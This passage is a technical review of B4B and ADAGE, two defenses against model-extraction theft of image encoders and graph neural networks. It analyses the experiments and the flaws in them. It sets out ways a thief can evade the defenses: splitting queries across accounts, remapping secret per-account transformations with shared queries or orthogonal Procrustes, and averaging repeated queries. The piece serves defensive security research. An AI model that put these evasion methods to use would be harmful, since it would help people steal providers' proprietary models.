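Lowering $\beta$ to 30% reduced the honest user's accuracy by 2.3 points, to 88.1%. That loss is small, but CIFAR10 is an easy case, with lower coverage than the other datasets in one of the comparisons. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 brought accuracy back to 90.17%. Part of that recovery may be because this user sent 50,000 images, while the others sent the whole dataset of 60,000.

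The accuracy of the stolen copies doesn't closely follow the amount of noise. A $\beta$ of 30% adds more noise than a $\beta$ of 50% at any coverage, yet with 50,000 queries it led to a copy about twice as accurate (30.82% against 15.52%). Results probably vary a good deal between separate thefts with the same setting. The paper's margins of error for these copies are mostly below a tenth of a percentage point, so they may come from testing one copy several times.

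Of these settings, $\beta = 50\%$ looks best because it does no visible harm to the honest user and keeps both copies below 17%. But it would set $\sigma$ to 0.06 at 40% coverage and 0.25 at 45%, and none of the honest users came near that much coverage. Dubiński and colleagues warn that the stricter settings could harm customers whose tasks are more complicated than CIFAR10.

### Customers who explore as widely as a thief

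In the accuracy tests, every honest user sent one image dataset with ten classes. The broadest legitimate task the researchers examined was classifying 118 dog breeds. They measured its coverage, which fell between that of CIFAR10 and the full ImageNet, but not the accuracy a user would get on it.

None of these users resembles a search engine or a document platform, which embeds whatever its customers upload. A stock-photo agency with 100,000 varied pictures would probably cover about as much of the space as the thief with LAION pictures, and B4B would add about as much noise to its answers. Someone sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories could also be treated like a thief, because they might send exactly the pictures that the ImageNet thief sent, and the records of the two accounts would then look alike.

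Customers like these probably send the most queries and pay the most, so a provider would be unlikely to want to degrade their embeddings automatically. It could instead review accounts with high coverage and exempt the businesses it recognizes. B4B would then work more as an alarm, and its success would depend on how well the provider can verify its customers' identities.

Coverage also depends on the encoder. With a smaller encoder trained on CIFAR10, images of clothing and house numbers filled fewer buckets than CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10 did. STL10 was one of the four honest customers' jobs in the main tests, but it had high coverage here. This dependence could help B4B protect a commercial encoder trained on far more varied data than ImageNet, because each customer's job might fill a smaller part of the space. The experiments used only image encoders, so they don't show whether the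 same holds for text.

### A thief who wants only one region

Some thieves may not want the whole encoder. Dziedzic and colleagues queried an ImageNet encoder with the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10 and trained a copy by direct matching. The copy scored 75.7% on CIFAR10, compared with 68.1% for a copy made from 100,000 ImageNet photographs without any defense.

B4B would do almost nothing against this theft. CIFAR10 fills less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, so $\sigma$ would stay at or below 0.0002, as it did for the honest CIFAR10 user. The thief would send the same pictures as that user and get equally clean answers. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a thief of this kind.

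But such a theft does limited damage. The copy was about 15 points worse than the original on CIFAR10 and did badly on other tasks, scoring only 27.3% on STL10, which has similar classes. Someone who wants to classify animals and vehicles would do better to pay a few dollars for the real encoder. A narrow copy makes more sense for a competitor who wants to sell embeddings for one kind of picture, or for a company that would otherwise pay for millions of similar queries.

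### Noise that grows with the customer

An account's coverage never falls in B4B, so an honest account may get less accurate vectors the longer it uses the service. An archive that keeps adding new subjects could receive nearly exact vectors at first and noisy ones later. This would especially affect search, which compares each new vector with the stored ones.

Suppose embeddings have 2,048 numbers and a length of 1. The cosine between an exact vector and the noisy version of it is then about

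$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2048\,\sigma^2}}$$

In the main setting, this is 0.999 at 40% coverage, 0.97 at 50% and 0.57 at 60%. If a document were embedded early and again at 60% coverage, the two embeddings would not be very similar. With longer vectors, the drop would be just as steep but would come at a higher coverage.

Embedding everything again wouldn't help the archive, because all the new embeddings would carry the current level of noise. The provider could empty the buckets every few months, but this would also reset the count for a patient thief. It would also have to decide whether to tell customers how much noise they are getting. Telling them would let a thief know when to stop, but customers who aren't told would see their search results get worse without knowing why.

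The experiments don't test any of this. Each honest user sent a single collection, whose coverage levels off after a while, and used the embeddings for one classifier.

### Charging for coverage

Besides puzzles and waits, Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a provider could use coverage to decide how much more to charge a user or how much disk space the user must reserve. They tested none of these. Unlike noise, such penalties would leave the embeddings exact, so old and new vectors would still match, and a customer with varied data could decide whether the service was worth the penalty.

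Large honest customers might still pay more than the thief. Suppose a provider charges 1,000 times the normal price once an account passes 80% coverage. At OpenAI's price for its larger model, a thief past that threshold would pay $6,500 instead of $6.50 to embed 100,000 texts of 500 tokens. A document platform past the same threshold would pay $650,000 instead of $650 to embed 10 million texts of that length.

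Two of their other suggestions would change the embeddings differently. A provider could compress the vectors more as coverage rises, or train an extra layer that keeps quality high only in and around the buckets that customers use often. The extra layer would spare customers with common tasks, but those with unusual pictures might get poor embeddings from their first query.

These penalties depend on the coverage of a single account. An account that sends 1,000 queries can fill at most 1,000 buckets, or 24% of the total, and in the main setting its $\sigma$ stays below 0.0001 whichever queries it sends. A hundred such accounts could collect 100,000 nearly exact embeddings, so B4B also gives each account its own version of the embedding space.

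## Giving each account its own version of the embedding space

B4B applies a different secret transformation to each account's embeddings to stop thieves from avoiding its noise by using several accounts. Vectors from two accounts are then incompatible, so a thief has to learn a mapping between their spaces before training a copy on both. In tests, thieves with several accounts made better copies than a thief who sent the same number of queries from one account, but the copies were still poor. The protection is probably weaker than those tests suggest, because a thief can undo any transformation that keeps embeddings fully useful to honest customers.

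### Dividing the space among accounts

A thief can keep each account's coverage low without knowing where the buckets are, by having each account stick to a few subjects, as an honest customer would. Suppose four accounts each cover a different quarter of the buckets, which is no more than an honest customer might cover. In B4B's main setting, the thief gets nearly exact answers across the whole space, while a single account that covered all four quarters would get very noisy ones.

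Without a further defense, the thief could combine the four sets of answers into one training set. Dubiński and colleagues therefore have the provider draw a random transformation $T_U$ for each new account $U$. If the encoder produces the vector $r$ for a query, the account receives $T_U(r)$. Each account keeps the same transformation, so its vectors remain comparable with each other.

The researchers required that these transformations leave customers' downstream tasks working as well as before and be hard for an attacker to reverse.

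### Five ways to change a vector

The table shows what each of B4B's five transformations could do to the vector (0.7, −0.2, 0.3).

| Transformation | What the provider does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Multiplies the numbers by 2, −1 and 3, then adds 1, 0.5 and −2 | (2.4, 0.7, −1.1) |
| Padding | Attaches the constants 0.5 and −0.4 | (0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5, −0.4) |
| Added constants | Inserts the constant 0.5 at a random position | (0.7, 0.5, −0.2, 0.3) |
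| Shuffling | Changes the order of the numbers | (0.3, 0.7, −0.2) |
| Binary | Cuts the space in two at random several times and records the vector's side of each cut | (1, 1, 0) |

An affine transformation multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so each new number can be a mixture of all the old ones. The example is a simple case in which each new number depends on only one old number. For the binary result, the three cuts test whether the sum of the first two numbers is positive (0.5, yes), whether the sum of the last two is positive (0.1, yes), and whether the third number is larger than the first (no).

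The provider can combine transformations, for example by padding a vector and then shuffling it. It also picks the details of each transformation at random for each account, so two accounts with shuffled vectors get different orders. A vector of 2,048 numbers can be shuffled in about $10^{5894}$ ways, and Dubiński and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't guess the right transformation and reverse it.

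The number of possible transformations is a poor measure of security. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles. A thief with two accounts doesn't have to guess how their embedding spaces are related, because they can work it out by sending the same inputs from both accounts and comparing the results.

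### What honest users lose

To measure the effect on honest users, Dubiński and colleagues trained linear classifiers on transformed embeddings without any noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the first four columns for their main encoder and the last two for DINO.

| Transformation | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 (DINO) | SVHN (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
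| None | 90.41 | 95.08 | 75.47 | 91.22 | 94.51 | 70.66 |
| Affine | 90.24 | 95.05 | 74.96 | 91.42 | 94.25 | 69.77 |
| Padding and shuffling | 90.40 | 95.34 | 75.47 | 91.38 | 94.72 | 70.44 |
| Affine, padding and shuffling | 90.18 | 95.03 | 74.86 | 91.35 | 94.26 | 69.49 |
| Binary | 88.78 | 94.72 | 68.42 | 88.91 | 92.96 | 59.53 |

Except for the binary version, the transformations lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, and some scores rose slightly. Padding, shuffling and reversible affine transformations lose no information, so these small differences must come from how the classifiers were trained.

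The binary transformation loses information because it keeps only which side of each cut a vector is on. Scores on house numbers fell by 7 points with the main encoder and 11 points with DINO. Customers who need to read house numbers would notice that drop, though those with simple tasks might not.

### Stealing with two to six accounts

Dubiński and colleagues first tested how well a thief can remap vectors when there is no noise. Their simulated thief sent the same inputs from two accounts and trained a linear model to turn each vector from the second account into the matching vector from the first. They then sent 10,000 test images through both accounts and compared the remapped vectors with the first account's vectors. The binary transformation left the largest errors, even after 10,000 shared queries.

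The main test added B4B's noise and gave each account a different random affine transformation. Two accounts sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs each, and the thief used the first 10,000 from both to learn how to map the second account's vectors into the first account's space. The thief then applied this mapping and trained a copy on all the answers. The researchers repeated the theft with up to six accounts, keeping the total at about 100,000 queries. The table shows the copies' accuracy in percent.

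| Accounts | Queries per account | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no defense | 100,000 | 68.10 | 63.10 | 61.50 | 89.00 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 12.01 | 13.94 | 19.96 | 69.63 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 39.56 | 38.50 | 23.41 | 77.01 |
| 3 | 33,300 | 33.87 | 38.57 | 21.16 | 72.95 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 33.98 | 34.52 | 21.21 | 70.71 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 32.65 | 32.45 | 29.63 | 70.12 |
| 6 | 16,700 | 26.62 | 26.85 | 24.32 | 70.51 |

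With two accounts, the copy was more than three times as accurate on CIFAR10 as with one, but still far below the 68.1% that the thief could reach without a defense. Most of the improvement didn't require a second account, since a thief who stopped after 50,000 queries from a single account got 35.72% accuracy. Making another 50,000 queries from a second account added only about 4 points.

Splitting the queries also helped the thief in every other setting the researchers tried.

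| Encoder and setting | One account, 100,000 queries (CIFAR10, %) | Several accounts, 100,000 queries in total (CIFAR10, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Main encoder, main setting | 12.01 | 39.56 (two accounts) |
| Main encoder, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 17.73 | 33.43 (two accounts) |
| Main encoder, $\beta = 50\%$ | 16.27 | 30.14 (two accounts) |
| Main encoder, $\beta = 30\%$ | 9.57 | 29.15 (two accounts) |
| Main encoder, $\beta = 30\%$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10.35 | 33.15 (four accounts) |
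| DINO | 19.27 | 45.56 (two accounts) |

Stricter noise settings are less effective against several accounts than against one. Lowering $\beta$ from 80% to 50% more than halved the accuracy of the single-account copy made with 50,000 queries, but the accuracy of the two-account copy fell only from 39.56% to 30.14%.

These experiments probably didn't test the thief the transformations are meant to stop, who gives each account a different part of the space. Dubiński and colleagues don't mention sorting the ImageNet photographs by subject. If each account sent a random selection, it would have explored much more of the space than an account limited to one part, and got noisier answers. A thief who divided the space carefully might do better than the table suggests.

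### Are ten accounts too many?

According to Dubiński and colleagues, adding accounts eventually makes theft impractical, because a thief with ten accounts has no usable data left. This follows from their choice of 100,000 queries in total and 10,000 per account to learn the remapping, which means ten accounts use every query on remapping.

Even then, the thief would keep the first account's 10,000 answers, which need no remapping. More importantly, the thief isn't limited to 100,000 queries in total. With 19,000 queries from each of ten accounts, the thief could send the same 10,000 pictures from every account and still get answers for 100,000 different pictures. At OpenAI's price for its larger text model, the extra 90,000 queries would cost $5.85 if each were 500 tokens long. The thief might also need fewer shared queries.

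Most of the damage to the six-account copy must have come from the noise or from errors in the remapping, not from a shortage of data. If all six accounts sent the same 10,000 shared pictures, the thief still had answers for about 50,000 different pictures. Without a defense, 50,000 queries were enough for a copy with 65.2% accuracy on CIFAR10, while the six-account copy reached 26.62%.

Each account sent only a third as many queries as in the two-account test, so the noise should have been lower. Remapping errors are therefore a likely cause, although the noise in these experiments may not have followed the published formula, as the single-account results suggested.

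Dubiński and colleagues also consider a thief who links accounts in a chain. The first account shares some queries with the second, the second shares others with the third, and so on, so no account has to send pictures from every part of the space. They reject this as impractical because the number of remappings would grow super-exponentially with the number of accounts. That appears to be a mistake, because a chain of $n$ accounts needs only $n-1$ remappings, one per link, or 99 for 100 accounts. Even remapping every possible pair would take only $n(n-1)/2$, or 4,950 for 100 accounts.

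They may have been thinking of the number of ways to link the accounts without loops, which is $n^{n-2}$ and does grow that fast, but the thief needs only one of them.

Errors also add up along a long chain of accounts. A vector has to pass through 99 remappings to get from the hundredth account to the first. If each remapping adds an independent error of the same size, the typical total error is about 10 times that of a single remapping. This helps the defense when the remappings are inaccurate and makes no difference when they are exact.

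### Why the remapping exists

If there is no noise, a remapping can be perfect for all of B4B's transformations except the binary one. This is because shuffling, padding and inserting constants are all affine transformations, and any combination of affine transformations is also affine.

The same conclusion follows from what customers want, whichever transformation the provider picks. Let $r$ be the encoder's original vector and $z = T(r)$ the vector that the customer gets. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector and adds constants. Suppose that every linear probe works as well on $z$ as on $r$. One very simple probe just reads off the first number of $r$, so some weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, plus a constant, must equal that number. The same is true of the second number, the third and all the rest. Written together, these sums are

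$$r = Wz + b$$

for some matrix $W$ and vector $b$. The original vector is therefore an affine function of the transformed one.

Now take two accounts. If the first account's vectors are $z_1 = A_1 r + c_1$ and the second account's satisfy $r = W_2 z_2 + b_2$, then

$$z_1 = A_1 W_2\, z_2 + (A_1 b_2 + c_1)$$

which is an affine remapping from the second account's space to the first's. If the first account had a transformation that preserved all linear probes but wasn't affine, affine functions could still carry both accounts' vectors into a common space, namely the original one.

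Suppose the original embedding is a single number $r$, and the first account receives $z_1 = 2r + 1$ while the second receives $z_2 = -r + 0.5$. The remapping between them is then $z_1 = -2z_2 + 2$. For $r = 0.7$, the accounts get 2.4 and −0.2, and $-2 \times (-0.2) + 2 = 2.4$. A thief who sees both accounts' answers to two different queries can plot them as two points and draw a straight line through them to get the remapping, without learning $r$ or either secret transformation.

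With 2,048 numbers per vector, each number of the remapped vector depends on 2,048 weights and one constant. Each shared query gives one equation for these 2,049 unknowns, so 2,049 shared queries determine the remapping exactly if there is no noise and the query vectors don't all lie in a flat, lower-dimensional part of the space. If all of the encoder's vectors lie in such a part, fewer queries are enough.

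Dubiński and colleagues illustrate an affine transformation that multiplies each number in the embedding by its own factor and then adds its own constant. This transformation is even weaker, because two shared queries would be enough to undo it, as in the example with one number.

These counts conflict with the heading above the researchers' remapping test, which says that adversaries can't remap perfectly. The test had no noise and up to 10,000 shared queries, almost five times as many as the general affine case requires. The heading is right for the binary transformation, but for the others, any remaining error must have come from the way the linear model was trained.

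Sending 2,049 shared queries wouldn't raise an account's coverage much either. They can fill at most about half of the 4,096 buckets, and at that coverage $\sigma$ is still below 0.006 in the main setting.

Earlier work had examined such transformations as a way for a thief to disguise a stolen encoder, and found that they hid little. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) developed a test of whether a suspect encoder derives from the owner's private training data. The test could still distinguish stolen encoders from independently trained ones even if a thief shuffled the numbers in the stolen encoder's vectors or applied a linear transformation to them. The transformed vectors kept the statistical traces that the owner was looking for, much as B4B's transformed vectors keep the information that a thief wants.

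Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim in the abstract of *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* that they defeated all three parts of B4B and stole encoders that perform almost as well as the original.

### Ways to make remapping fail

The argument above depends on exact answers and a transformation that preserves every linear probe. A provider can drop either condition, but doing so makes the service worse for honest customers.

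More noise is the simplest option. With noisy answers, the thief has to estimate the remapping, usually by least squares. Let $m$ be the number of shared queries, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the first account's answers. The uncertainty in the estimate then adds a squared error of roughly

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d+1}{m-d-1}$$

to each remapped number. With 2,048 dimensions, this comes to about 2.2 times the noise variance for 3,000 shared queries, but only a quarter of it for 10,000. Sending more shared queries averages out most of this error. The noise in the second account's own answers also gets in the way. It can hide directions in which the embeddings vary very little, and it remains in every vector that the thief remaps.

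The same noise would affect honest customers, because their classifiers are also linear functions fitted to noisy vectors. Moderate noise might hurt a thief more, since a thief wants all 2,048 numbers, while sorting pictures into ten classes may need only the directions in which the embeddings vary strongly. But the weak directions probably matter least for the quality of the copy, and in the single-account tests a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.1 barely affected either the honest user or the copy.

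A provider could instead use transformations that discard information, as the binary one does. If every account loses different details, no remapping can restore what is missing from a given vector. The binary transformation reduced accuracy slightly for animals and vehicles and substantially for house numbers, as the accuracy table shows. Dubiński and colleagues chose the length of the binary vectors to keep as much information as possible. Shorter vectors would be harder to remap but also less useful.

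Finally, the provider could preserve only the information that a customer's task needs. A customer who sorts shoes could get vectors that separate kinds of shoes and contain little other information. At the extreme, the provider would be selling a classifier instead of an embedding. Restricting the vectors this way would limit what a thief could collect from any one account, but the provider would have to know each customer's task in advance, and customers would have to embed their old pictures again to answer a new question about them.

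### Search by similarity

Linear classifiers can adapt to an affine transformation because training chooses new weights, but search can't adapt this way. A search engine typically embeds a query and looks for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. This similarity depends only on the angles between vectors, which most affine transformations change.

Suppose a query points at 45 degrees in a two-dimensional space, and two documents point at 65 and 20 degrees. The first document is the better match, since it is 20 degrees from the query and the second is 25. If the provider doubles the first number in every vector, the gaps become 20.4 and 16.3 degrees, and the second document becomes the better match. The customer has no reason to suspect a problem, because the vectors are consistent and the results look plausible.

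The only affine transformations of a space that preserve all cosine similarities are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, in any combination. Shuffling the dimensions preserves them because it is a combination of reflections, and padding with zeros preserves them too. Padding with other constants makes all vectors more alike, but it doesn't change the order of the results if the original vectors all have the same length. For example, with the constants 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 and vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.87 and a similarity of 0.2 becomes 0.47. A customer who treats everything above 0.85 as a duplicate would then get false matches.

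The binary transformation approximately preserves angles if its cuts are random planes through the origin. The fraction of digits that differ between two vectors then estimates the angle between them. With 2,048 digits, the estimate is typically within about 2 degrees, which may be accurate enough for a first pass through a large database but not for ranking documents that are almost equally relevant.

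Dubiński and colleagues tested only classification, so they don't show how much B4B's random affine transformations would harm search. A provider whose customers mainly use embeddings for search would probably have to use only rotations and reflections, which are easier to undo. In 2,048 dimensions, these transformations have about 2.1 million free parameters, half as many as general affine transformations, so an attacker can estimate them more accurately despite noise.

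The standard method for finding such a remapping is called orthogonal Procrustes. Put the first account's answers to the shared queries in the columns of a matrix $A$ and the second account's in $B$. The method looks for

$$\min_{R} \lVert A - RB \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I$$

The expression sums the squared distances between the first account's vectors and the remapped vectors from the second, and the condition restricts $R$ to rotations and reflections. This problem has an exact solution, $R = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $AB^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$.

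Engineers also have a legitimate use for this method, which lets them switch to a new encoder without embedding a whole database again. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) embedded 20,000 stored documents with both an old and a new encoder, learned the rotation between them, and used it to search the old database with queries from the new encoder. On a million news articles, the rotated queries achieved 97.4% of the recall (the share of the ten best matches that the search finds) that a full re-embedding would have given. For two image encoders, the figure was 94.2%.

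Rotated vectors that two accounts receive from the same encoder should be easier to match than vectors from two different encoders. Still, these results deserve some caution, because Vejendla reports 65.2% on the news articles with no remapping. That seems too high, since *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors from text encoders built on different base models matched no better than chance until they were translated.

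### Customers with more than one account

*When the Bill Falls* (2026) notes that vector databases treat the embedding model as fixed. Once each account has its own embedding space, that assumption fails whenever a database holds vectors from two accounts.

Customers could have ordinary reasons to compare vectors from different accounts. One department might embed a company's documents and another its searches. Two firms might merge and want to combine their archives. A research group might publish the vectors for a large text collection so that others can search it without paying to embed it again. A software vendor might store an index for clients who use their own accounts to embed their searches. All of these work today if everyone uses the same encoder, but would fail without an error message if each account had its own transformation.

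A provider could give all accounts in one organization the same transformation, but it would have to verify which accounts belong together, and this still wouldn't help people who share vectors across organizations. It could also offer to convert vectors from one account's space to another's, but then it would have to decide who may request a conversion. Once the defense began, existing customers' stored vectors would no longer match new ones, and they would have to pay to embed everything again unless the provider exempted them.

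Customers could also solve the problem themselves. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) describes how to embed a small set of anchor documents with both an old and a new encoder, then align the two spaces with orthogonal Procrustes. A customer who merged two archives could do the same with two accounts. The anchor documents would look like a thief's shared queries, so a provider that punished shared queries would also punish these customers.

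### Remapping without shared queries

If two supposedly unrelated accounts send thousands of identical pictures, they may well belong to the same person. The provider could check for this by storing a short fingerprint of every input and comparing them across accounts, though it would have to allow for popular images, public test datasets and customers who have a good reason to share queries.

Jha and colleagues showed that aligning two embedding spaces doesn't always require shared inputs. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings from one encoder's space to another's using two sets of vectors that come from different texts. It trains neural networks to carry vectors from each space into a common space and out again, with several goals at once:

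- A classifier trained to tell translated vectors from real ones should fail.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Two vectors should have about the same dot product after translation as before.

Most experiments used a million training passages from each encoder, with no passage in both sets. Between encoders built on different base models, 82% to 100% of translated vectors, depending on the pair, were closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. The average cosine similarity to the correct vector was between 0.74 and 0.87.

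So a provider can't assume that two accounts are safe from remapping just because they never send the same input. Embeddings from two accounts that share an encoder have even more in common than embeddings from two different encoders. Without noise, if both accounts send the same kind of input, their clouds of vectors have the same shape, apart from the secret transformation. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same kind of alignment with linear transformations, the form that a remapping between B4B accounts takes.

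But this result is still some way from a successful theft. Jha and colleagues wanted to recover information about the texts behind leaked vectors, not to train a copy of an encoder. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which is close enough to pick the right passage out of thousands but gives only a rough target for training a copy. The method was also unstable, so the researchers had to train several times and keep the best result.

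The method worked less well on data unlike its training data. On medical records, translators trained on questions and Wikipedia text correctly matched 1% to 60% of records when the encoders had different base models. For translations to or from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, the figure ranged from 0% to 72% on ordinary passages. Nobody has shown that the method works between two image encoders like those B4B was tested on.

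This kind of alignment would be harder if a thief divided the space among accounts. If one account sends only animals and another only buildings, their clouds of vectors have different shapes even before any transformation. Uneven affine transformations would change the dot products that the defense aims to preserve, whereas rotations would not.

The amount of data may be the biggest obstacle. For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from one and reduced the number from the other. With 50,000 vectors, 81% of translations found the correct match, but with 10,000 only 1% did. An account that sends 1,000 queries to stay under B4B's coverage limits would provide far too few vectors. The thief would need to send many more queries from each account, and B4B would add noise to the embeddings unless each account kept to a narrow range of subjects.

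## ADAGE: the same idea applied to graph models

Dubiński and colleagues built B4B for image encoders. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) adapts it to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the members of a network. The defense counts how many regions of the training network an account's queries have reached and makes the answers worse as the count rises. In tests with a single account, many stolen copies did no better than guessing. The protection was weaker against a thief with several accounts. A thief who needs only a hundred answers would also get nearly all of them undamaged.

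### What a graph model returns

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. Each node has features, such as the words in a paper's abstract. A graph neural network (GNN) computes an embedding for a node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbors. After one round, the embedding reflects the direct neighbors, and after two rounds it also reflects the neighbors of those neighbors. Companies use GNNs to recommend products and detect fraud.

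A customer sends nodes with their features and links. Some services return a list of class probabilities for each node, while others return an embedding or a point on a two-dimensional map. The maps come from t-SNE, a visualization method that places similar nodes close together. A thief can train a copy of the model from any of these outputs.

### Counting communities

ADAGE divides the embedding space with the help of the training graph.

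1. The owner runs the Louvain algorithm on the graph. It finds communities, which are groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest.
2. The owner computes the center of each community in the embedding space.
3. When a query arrives, ADAGE computes its embedding, finds the nearest center and marks that community as reached by the account.
4. The account's coverage $\tau$ is the number of communities it has reached, divided by the total number $K$.

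If there are 300 communities and an account's first ten queries land nearest to six different centers, its coverage is 2%. According to the paper, ADAGE stores a single number per account, but the algorithm must also record which communities the account has already reached, which takes 38 bytes for 300 communities.

The penalty depends on the type of output. For embeddings, ADAGE adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ follows B4B's formula, with $\tau$ as the coverage and the $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ from B4B's main setting. The owner chooses $\beta$, the coverage at which $\sigma$ reaches 1, separately for each graph. For two-dimensional maps, ADAGE adds the same noise to the embedding before projecting it.

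Noise works badly on class probabilities, because a thief can train a good copy from the most likely class alone, and moderate noise rarely changes which class that is. ADAGE instead swaps the probability of the predicted class with that of a randomly drawn class. The chance of a swap is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta(1-2\tau)}}$$

with $\eta = 10$. The draw can pick the predicted class again, so at full coverage the label is close to a uniformly random class. The table shows both penalties, with the lowest and highest values of $\beta$ in the experiments.

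| Coverage | Chance of a swap | $\sigma$ with $\beta = 40\%$ | $\sigma$ with $\beta = 90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.00003 | 0.000004 |
| 20% | 0.25% | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 40% | 12% | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 50% | 32 | 0.002 |
| 70% | 98% | 32,000 | 0.05 |

### How bad the copies were

Xu and colleagues first checked that varied queries help an attacker steal a model. On ACM, a network of 3,025 research papers, they stole a model once by querying random nodes and once by querying nodes that resembled each other. For all three outputs, the random nodes gave copies with higher accuracy and higher fidelity, which is the share of nodes on which the copy and the original agree.

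The main tests used six graphs. The nodes are research papers in four of them (ACM, DBLP, Pubmed and Citeseer), products that people buy together in Amazon, and physicists who write papers together in Coauthor. The researchers trained each model on a random fifth of the nodes. The thief held another 30% of the nodes and queried up to a quarter of those, or 226 nodes on ACM and about 2,600 on Coauthor. The table gives the copies' accuracy in percent at the highest number of queries. Each range covers four GNN architectures.

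| Graph | Classes | From probabilities, no defense | From probabilities, ADAGE | From embeddings, no defense | From embeddings, ADAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 3 | 85.5–88.5 | 30.5–36.9 | 78.7–87.3 | 26.1–32.0 |
| DBLP | 4 | 71.4–76.0 | 18.7–39.9 | 70.5–81.9 | 15.9–33.0 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 83.8–85.3 | 33.2–44.6 | 83.6–86.4 | 23.3–32.4 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 75.4–80.5 | 23.4–31.0 | 75.7–82.1 | 14.5–24.7 |
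| Amazon | 8 | 86.3–93.6 | 31.4–40.6 | 79.9–94.0 | 13.4–29.5 |
| Coauthor | 5 | 92.8–93.8 | 51.3–57.3 | 92.1–94.1 | 24.0–52.0 |

On ACM, random guessing among three classes would score 33%, so the defended copies were useless. The Coauthor copies look better, but with five classes a model can score well above the 20% expected from random guessing by always choosing a common class. The defense cut the accuracy of copies made from two-dimensional maps from 62–94% to 14–52%. On ACM, fidelity also fell, and the defense worked about as well when the thief's copy had a different architecture from the original.

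The undefended scores for embeddings probably overstate what the thief gained from the service, because in those tests the thief also knew the true classes of the nodes it queried and used them to train the copy's final layer. Anyone with 226 labeled nodes could train a small GNN on them without querying the service. Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate that model would be. It might well beat the defended copy's 32%, and a thief who noticed the noise could use that model instead.

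ADAGE also protected models that predict missing links. On the Cora citation network, it reduced the accuracy of a copy made from embeddings from 76.7% to 50.5%, which is about chance. It reduced the accuracy of another copy, made from probabilities, from 53.0% to 48.9%, but this is weak evidence for the defense because that copy was barely better than chance without it.

Xu and colleagues compared ADAGE with fixed noise on the ACM dataset. With fixed noise at $\sigma = 0.05$, the copied model still reached 87.5% accuracy. Raising $\sigma$ to 5 reduced that to 36.3% but also cut an honest user's accuracy to 37.0%. With ADAGE, the copied model reached 36.9% and the honest user 88.7%. The paper describes this as a test on embeddings, but its ADAGE scores are identical to those it reports for class probabilities, so the comparison may mix results from the two output types.

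No independent test of ADAGE seems to exist yet. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve attacks against twelve GNN defenses, including PRADA and fixed noise but not ADAGE. Most of the defenses did little to stop theft once the thief had a medium number of queries.

### Honest users who stay in one place

Each honest user in the main tests sent nodes from one community. On ACM, one such user lost 0.4 to 3.1 points of accuracy, depending on the architecture. Random variation probably explains most of the larger loss, since this user's coverage was around 20%, and at that level ADAGE changes at most one label in 400.

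Xu and colleagues also tested users whose nodes came from three or five communities. With five, accuracy was 3 to 5.4 points below the undefended model's accuracy on the whole test graph. They consider customers with broader needs rare and give fraud detection as an example of a local task. But a bank that screens all its transactions, or a shop that computes recommendations for all its customers, would send nodes from every part of its network. The researchers acknowledge that such users may face stronger penalties, but they didn't measure how much accuracy those users would lose.

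### Attackers who know about the defense

One adaptive attacker sent every query many times and averaged the answers. On ACM, up to 200 repetitions made almost no difference. With 2,000, the copy made from embeddings was still about 14% less accurate than without a defense, and the attacker had to send 452,000 queries instead of 226. ADAGE could block this attack completely by adding the same noise each time a query is repeated.

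Since 200 repetitions didn't help, the noise level $\sigma$ probably rose well above 1 once coverage passed $\beta$, as the formula allows. Averaging 200 answers reduces noise by a factor of 14, so a $\sigma$ of 1 would shrink to 0.07, not much more than the fixed noise that barely harmed a copy.

Another attacker knew the communities and kept most of its queries inside one of them. When it had perfect knowledge of the training graph, its copy reached 55.2% on ACM, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary attacker under ADAGE and 87.3% with no defense. The attacker avoided much of the noise but learned too little about the rest of the graph.

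### From two accounts to twenty

Xu and colleagues reused B4B's per-user transformations for embeddings and maps. On the ACM dataset, shuffling the numbers lowered honest users' performance by at most 0.4 points. Affine transformations lowered it by up to 1.7 points on three of the four architectures and by 4.2 points on the fourth, although the paper reports that every loss is below 3%.

Xu and colleagues tested account splitting by sending the same nodes from two accounts and training a linear model to map one account's two-dimensional points into the other's space. The remapping improved as the accounts shared more queries. For one architecture, the average cosine distance between matching points stayed above 0.2 until the accounts shared more than 80% of the thief's nodes, or about 726 nodes on the ACM dataset. They conclude that remapping is difficult and resource-intensive.

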